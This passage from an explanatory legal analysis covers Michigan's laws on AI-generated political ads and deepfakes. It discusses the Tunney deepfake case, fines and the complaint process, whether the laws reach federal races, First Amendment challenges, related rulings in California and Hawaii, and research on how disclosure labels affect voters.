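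The videos showed a real candidate doing things he had not done, and their timing suggests that someone was trying to damage him with Republican voters. Section 59 would have required a label only if someone had paid to advertise the videos. Section 932f could apply even to unpaid posts, but a defendant might argue that the videos were a joke, since the supposed group's name was a pun on Tunney's surname.

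Finding the person responsible was a more immediate problem. Tunney blamed an opponent, but all three of his Republican rivals denied involvement. He said the Michigan State Police were investigating, while the attorney general's office told Michigan News Source that it was not. The website and Facebook page had already disappeared, so a court order could have done little except stop the videos from being reposted.

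Tunney won the primary, then lost the special election on 5 May to Chedrick Greene, a Democrat. With 98% of votes counted, Greene led 36,575 to 24,491, according to CBS News' *Democrat Chedrick Greene wins Michigan Senate special election*. There is no evidence that the videos affected either result. Tunney ran for the seat again in November.

Tunney also sued a "controversial right-wing personality", according to MLive's *State Senate candidate Jason Tunney seeks $150000 in damages in deepfake lawsuit*. He alleged that the deepfakes had damaged his reputation. Jackson reported in July 2026 that Michigan's AI law had been used only once, when a state Senate candidate sued over a false portrayal, which appears to be Tunney's case. But section 932f does not provide for damages, so his $150,000 claim must depend on other law, most likely defamation or false light (a claim that someone has publicly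 given a false impression of a person).

Such claims are hard for candidates to win. In July 2026 the Michigan Court of Appeals upheld the dismissal of defamation and false-light claims over statements in a state Senate campaign, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *Schram v. Dow Silicones Corp* (2026). A candidate suing for defamation must generally prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. This may be easier to prove for a deepfake than for an ordinary political attack, because whoever fabricates a video knows that the events in it did not happen. Tunney would still have to connect the defendant to the videos.

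### What the sponsors said in 2026

Bierlein credited the law with preventing worse deepfakes. He pointed to an AI video in which Republican candidates and insiders made puns about the name of Mike Cox, a candidate for governor. He told Jackson that the video's makers could easily have made the same people look real and say things that damaged their campaigns. The law may have discouraged some deception, but Bierlein's example does not show that it did, because the makers may just have wanted to be funny. The Tunney videos also appeared almost two years after the law took effect.

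Tsernoglou was less satisfied, and told Jackson that legislators had not known how the technology would develop or foreseen some of its harmful uses. After Nesbitt's tractor video, she told Bridge Michigan that legislators "hadn't even considered" AI ads that incite political violence, and that she would want to "take a second look."

A rule against violent ads would need a different basis from the 2023 package. Both existing disclaimers identify artificial content, and an ad can carry either one and still encourage an attack. The First Amendment also lets states punish incitement only if the speaker intends to cause imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed, a test Nesbitt's video would probably not meet.

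## Enforcement, court challenges and evidence on labels

The fines for leaving the AI disclaimer off a political ad in Michigan are small. Section 59 of the Michigan Legislature's enrolled bill sets a civil fine of up to $250 for a first violation and up to $1,000 for each later one, and every unlabelled ad is a separate violation. Because the Senate removed the jail terms in 2023, a breach is only a state civil infraction and leaves no criminal record.

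### What the fines add up to

A committee that runs ten different unlabelled ads could be fined up to $9,250 if the first counts as a first violation ($250) and the other nine as subsequent ones ($1,000 each). The committee could argue that a "subsequent" violation has to follow an earlier ruling against it. All ten would then be first violations, with a maximum fine of $2,500.

Airing the same ad repeatedly probably doesn't increase the fine. Section 59 counts violations by "each qualified political advertisement that is distributed or aired", which most naturally means each separate ad, so one ad shown 200 times would be a single violation.

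These fines are tiny compared with what campaigns spend. Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, counted ads across the country, many of which did not disclose their use of AI. Spending averaged roughly $470,000 per ad, and a $250 fine is about 0.05% of that.

A much larger fine is conceivable under section 15 of the Michigan Legislature's *Michigan Campaign Finance Act* (1976), which lets the Secretary of State, after a hearing, order a fine of up to three times an "improper" expenditure, plus up to $1,000 per violation. If an unlabelled ad cost $50,000 and that spending counted as improper, the maximum for a single violation would be $151,000. But this reading would probably fail, because section 59 has its own scale of fines and courts usually apply a specific penalty rather than a general one.

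Prerecorded calls carry a heavier penalty. Someone who knowingly leaves the AI sentence off a call that needs it commits a misdemeanour, punishable by up to 93 days in jail, a fine of up to $1,000, or both. Leaving the disclaimer off a television campaign cannot lead to jail, even though such a campaign can cost millions and robocalls are cheap. The misdemeanour penalty was in section 47(6) until Proposal 2 renumbered it as 47(7).

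### How a complaint proceeds

Anyone can file a complaint with the Department of State. The complainant must sign it and certify, after reasonable inquiry, that evidence supports each factual claim. Outsiders rarely have an ad's production files, so they may struggle to show that AI made it. The Act lets a complainant instead certify that evidence is likely to emerge from further investigation. A false certificate is a civil violation, and the complainant may have to pay the other side's legal fees.

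The case then follows a timetable measured in business days.

| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| The department notifies the accused | 5 days after filing |
| The accused may respond | 15 days after the notice is mailed, plus 15 more for good cause |
| The complainant may reply | 10 days after the response is mailed, plus 10 more for good cause |
| The department posts whether there "may be reason to believe" a violation occurred | 45 days after it receives the reply |
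| The department tries to settle the matter informally | 90 days, after which it must take formal action |

The department can move faster. Under the Michigan Administrative Code, it dismisses a complaint if a preliminary review gives no reason to believe the allegation. But even without extensions, the first four steps can take 75 business days, or 15 weeks. A complaint filed on 8 September 2026, eight weeks before the general election, might not lead to a finding until the end of December or a formal hearing until May 2027.

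Most upheld complaints would probably end in a conciliation agreement, a settlement in which the advertiser might promise to label future ads. The agreement bars further civil or criminal action over the same conduct unless the advertiser breaks it. If talks fail over an unlabelled ad, which is a civil violation, the department can only hold a hearing. It can refer a call that omits the required sentence about AI to the attorney general as a criminal violation, and the attorney general then has 60 business days to decide whether to prosecute.

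Section 15 gives the department no power to take an ad off the air while it investigates. A rival candidate cannot sue either, because the Act rules out private lawsuits over violations of section 59. Michigan's labelling rule is weaker in this respect than many others. According to Pluribus News' *Midterms put deepfake election laws to test*, state laws on AI in campaigns often let candidates go to court over unlabelled ads that target them.

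If an alleged violation involves the Secretary of State, the secretary's immediate family or a connected campaign, the Act has the attorney general decide whether it occurred. This mattered in 2026, when Jocelyn Benson was both Secretary of State and a candidate for governor. A complaint about an ad from Benson's own campaign would clearly have gone to the attorney general, but it is less clear who would have handled a complaint about an opponent's ad attacking her.

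Campaigns unsure whether an ad needs a label can ask the department for a declaratory ruling, a formal answer based on the facts they submit. The department normally has 60 business days to rule. If it refuses, it must still issue an explanatory statement. A ruling on what "substantially" means would help advertisers generally, but a campaign that asked in September would probably not get an answer before the election.

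### Does section 59 cover races for Congress?

Section 59 names candidates for "federal, state, or local office", and Bridge Michigan reported that legislators meant it to cover federal campaigns. The department's contrary view rests on two definitions elsewhere in the Act. One defines a "candidate" as someone who seeks or holds an "elective office". The other excludes federal posts from "elective office", except in section 57, which restricts the use of public resources in campaigns. Under these definitions, someone running for Congress is not a "candidate".

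The department's reading has two weaknesses. It gives the word "federal" in section 59 little effect, while courts generally try to give effect to every word of a statute. Section 59 also covers ads relating to "any election to federal, state, or local office", whether or not they relate to a candidate. The Act defines "election" as one held in Michigan and does not exclude federal contests. An ad about a congressional race could therefore need a label even if nobody in the race is legally a candidate.

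Proposal 2 did not settle the matter. The version on MichiganVotes rewrote several of the Act's definitions but kept the exclusion of federal office.

Even if section 59 covers these races, federal law may override it. The Federal Election Campaign Act displaces state law "with respect to election to Federal office". The Federal Election Commission (FEC) reads this as covering campaign fundraising, spending and disclosure, while leaving states free to punish voting fraud and run their own elections. In 2012 it advised that federal law overrode a New Hampshire rule requiring disclosures in telephone surveys about federal candidates. Section 59 is also a disclosure rule in a campaign finance statute, so the same argument could be made against it. Section 932f has a better chance of surviving because it resembles a law against election fraud.

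No federal rule requires labels on AI-generated political ads. In September 2024 the FEC declined to write new rules on AI in campaign ads, saying that its existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation applies whatever technology is used. That ban is much narrower than section 59 because it mainly covers people who falsely claim to speak for a candidate or party.

### The Brink complaint

By July 2026, more than two years after the law took effect, the department had received only one complaint about a missing AI disclaimer. It was about the Michigan Values PAC ad that showed Bridget Brink, a Democrat running in the 7th Congressional District, on a folder on President Trump's desk.

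If the PAC's denial that it used AI is true, the ad did not need a label in any race and the complaint would fail. If the PAC did use AI, the complaint could still fail if the department decides that section 59 does not apply to a congressional contest. Sam May of the department told Bridge Michigan that officials were still considering whether the law could cover some kinds of spending on federal contests. The department might therefore treat an outside group differently from a federal candidate.

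One complaint is weak evidence of how many advertisers obeyed the law. Campaigns may have labelled their ads, or viewers may not have recognised AI in them. Rivals may have decided that a possible $250 fine was too small to justify filing a complaint. The count also stops before the autumn, when campaigns run many of their ads.

New York had a similar dispute in its race for governor. *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms* (Goldin, 2026) describes a 43-second ad from Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate, in which AI-generated versions of Governor Kathy Hochul and Mayor Zohran Mamdani walk through a park. Small text named Blakeman's campaign as the sponsor but did not mention AI, although New York law requires disclosure. The state Democratic Party complained to the Board of Elections in August.

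### AI in the 2026 Senate race

Much campaign material can fall outside both of Michigan's rules, as the state's US Senate race shows. Mike Rogers, the Republican candidate, drew national attention with an AI image that made him look far more muscular, Axios reported in *Michigan confronts AI election deepfakes*. In a press release titled *PRIORITIES*, the Michigan Democratic Party, which opposes Rogers, traced the image to a consultant paid by his campaign. The party said the campaign then posted an AI video of Rogers as a professional wrestler.

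Without paid promotion, neither post would have needed a label under section 59, even if the department applied that section to federal races. Section 932f does cover federal elections, but few viewers would have believed that Rogers had become a wrestler. The muscular picture was more plausible, but it changed how he looked without obviously showing him saying or doing anything, and it was apparently meant to flatter him, not to harm a rival.

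Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the same seat, appeared in an AI ad from Aric Nesbitt's campaign for governor. In the ad, the Statue of Liberty came to life and seemed to crush El-Sayed and Mamdani as they helped Benson. The ad carried the disclaimers. It would have needed a label unless it counted as satire, because it also targeted Benson, a candidate for state office. Under the department's reading, a Senate campaign could have used the same footage against El-Sayed alone without a label.

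### The free speech objection to labels

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. A required label takes space and time from the advertiser's own message. The three-second spoken disclaimer, for example, takes up a fifth of a 15-second video. The label can also imply that an ad is deceptive when the advertiser used AI only to draw an imaginary street.

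In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the US Supreme Court upheld a requirement that political ads name their sponsors, reasoning that voters benefit from knowing who is speaking. But in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), it struck down an Ohio law that required names on campaign leaflets. Michigan can argue that its AI label is closer to the sponsor notice, because it states a fact and leaves the advertiser free to say anything else. A challenger would reply that voters learn much less from an AI label than from a sponsor's name.

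Section 59 is hardest to defend when the label exaggerates how much of an ad is artificial, because compelling a misleading statement is harder to justify than compelling a true one.

Ilana Beller of Public Citizen called Michigan's law "really strong" compared with other states' laws. Her group helped write the law, Michigan Public (2026) reported, so it is not a neutral judge. Its legal argument is that disclosure is a measured response that still lets voters see political speech, including satire. Minnesota's law is much stricter. According to WashU Law's *Political Media*, it bans unauthorised deepfakes meant to injure a candidate or influence an election, even if they carry a disclaimer.

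### Rulings on California's and Hawaii's laws

Courts have struck down deepfake laws in California and Hawaii on First Amendment grounds, according to Axios' *AI deepfakes test Oregon election law* (2026). Both laws resembled section 932f more than section 59.

California's AB 2839 restricted deceptive election content in the 120 days before an election. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody video with a cloned voice of Kamala Harris, challenged the law. In 2024 a federal court blocked most of it, finding that it was likely overbroad and likely restricted protected expression, including satire (MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content*). The law allowed parody only with a label in letters as large as the largest text in the video, and on Kohls's video that label would have filled the screen.

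Like AB 2839, section 932f singles out false election content, applies for a limited period before a vote, and allows private lawsuits. A parody convincing enough to fool a reasonable viewer could also be at risk under section 932f.

Michigan's rule is narrower in other ways. It requires proof that the distributor knew the media was false and meant to deceive voters, while California's rule also covered people who recklessly ignored the possibility that it was false. California's rule also applied to false content about election officials and voting equipment. In Michigan, the disclaimer only has to be about as large as most of the other text, and judges cannot block a video before a full hearing.

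Hawaii's law, like Michigan's, allowed deepfakes with a disclaimer. But it applied from February until the general election in even-numbered years, and it covered reckless distribution. Michigan's 90-day window and knowledge requirement answer some of the objections to such a broad law, but the basic problem remains that the state is punishing political speech for its content.

California also has a plain labelling law, AB 2355, which requires political committees to disclose ads that AI generated or substantially altered. It is California's closest equivalent to section 59, and the ruling against AB 2839 did not concern it. X Corp., Elon Musk's company, successfully challenged another California law, AB 2655, which required large social media platforms to block political deepfakes. Michigan does not require platforms to do this.

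The rulings from California and Hawaii do not bind judges in Michigan, which is in a different federal appeals circuit, the Sixth. *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2016) is a more important precedent there. In that case, the Sixth Circuit struck down Ohio's ban on false statements about candidates, objecting that Ohio did not screen out frivolous complaints, punished even trivial falsehoods and could not guarantee a decision before the election. Section 932f meets the first objection with its early check on lawsuits and the second by requiring a likely effect on voters, but it does little to ensure a decision before the election.

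Michigan's rules remained in force during the 2026 campaign. Before the November election, Axios listed Michigan among about 29 states with election deepfake laws in effect.

### How labels affect viewers

The free speech argument depends partly on whether labels help voters. In the most relevant experiment, published in October 2024, Scott Babwah Brennen and colleagues at New York University's Center on Technology Policy showed about 1,000 people video ads from fictional candidates. Some ads had no label, and others carried wording from Michigan's or Florida's law. The Michigan wording was the manipulation disclaimer from section 932f. Florida's said generative AI had helped create the ad, which is closer to what section 59 requires.

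The labels lowered people's opinion of the candidate who ran the ad. In attack ads, they hurt the attacker and did not help the person attacked. Real candidates might be hurt less, because voters already have opinions about them.

This gives campaigns a reason to leave the label off. An honest campaign that uses AI for a harmless background picture may lose support by disclosing it, while a rival that omits the label risks a small fine months after the vote. The effect could also discourage campaigns from using AI at all, which may please some voters but is not the stated purpose of section 59.

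A label can inform people without making them more sceptical of the message. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani, Shi and colleagues showed AI-written arguments about public policies to 1,601 Americans. They told some participants that an AI had written the message and others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no label. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. Although 94.6% of those who saw a label believed it, the labels did not significantly affect persuasion or judgments of accuracy.

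That study used written arguments, which section 59 does not cover, and it stated the authorship plainly. A few seconds of small text in a video would be easier to miss. But the result suggests that more noticeable labels would not necessarily protect voters from a persuasive ad.

### Rules against deception, whatever the tool

Brennen proposes regulating deception instead of software, so a campaign that uses AI to draw a sunset would not need a label. The Brink dispute shows the appeal of this approach, because the department has to ask how the PAC put Brink on the folder even though voters would see the same image whatever the method.

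A rule that covers every tool would also keep challengers to Michigan's law from arguing in court that the state cannot be serious about deception if it ignores fakes made by hand. But the more kinds of falsehood a rule covers, the more it resembles the Ohio law that the Sixth Circuit struck down. Officials would also have to decide which edited pictures are deceptive, a judgment they don't have to make under section 59, which depends only on whether AI made the pictures. Legislators could limit this risk by covering only realistic fakes of identifiable people and keeping section 932f's requirements of knowledge and intent.
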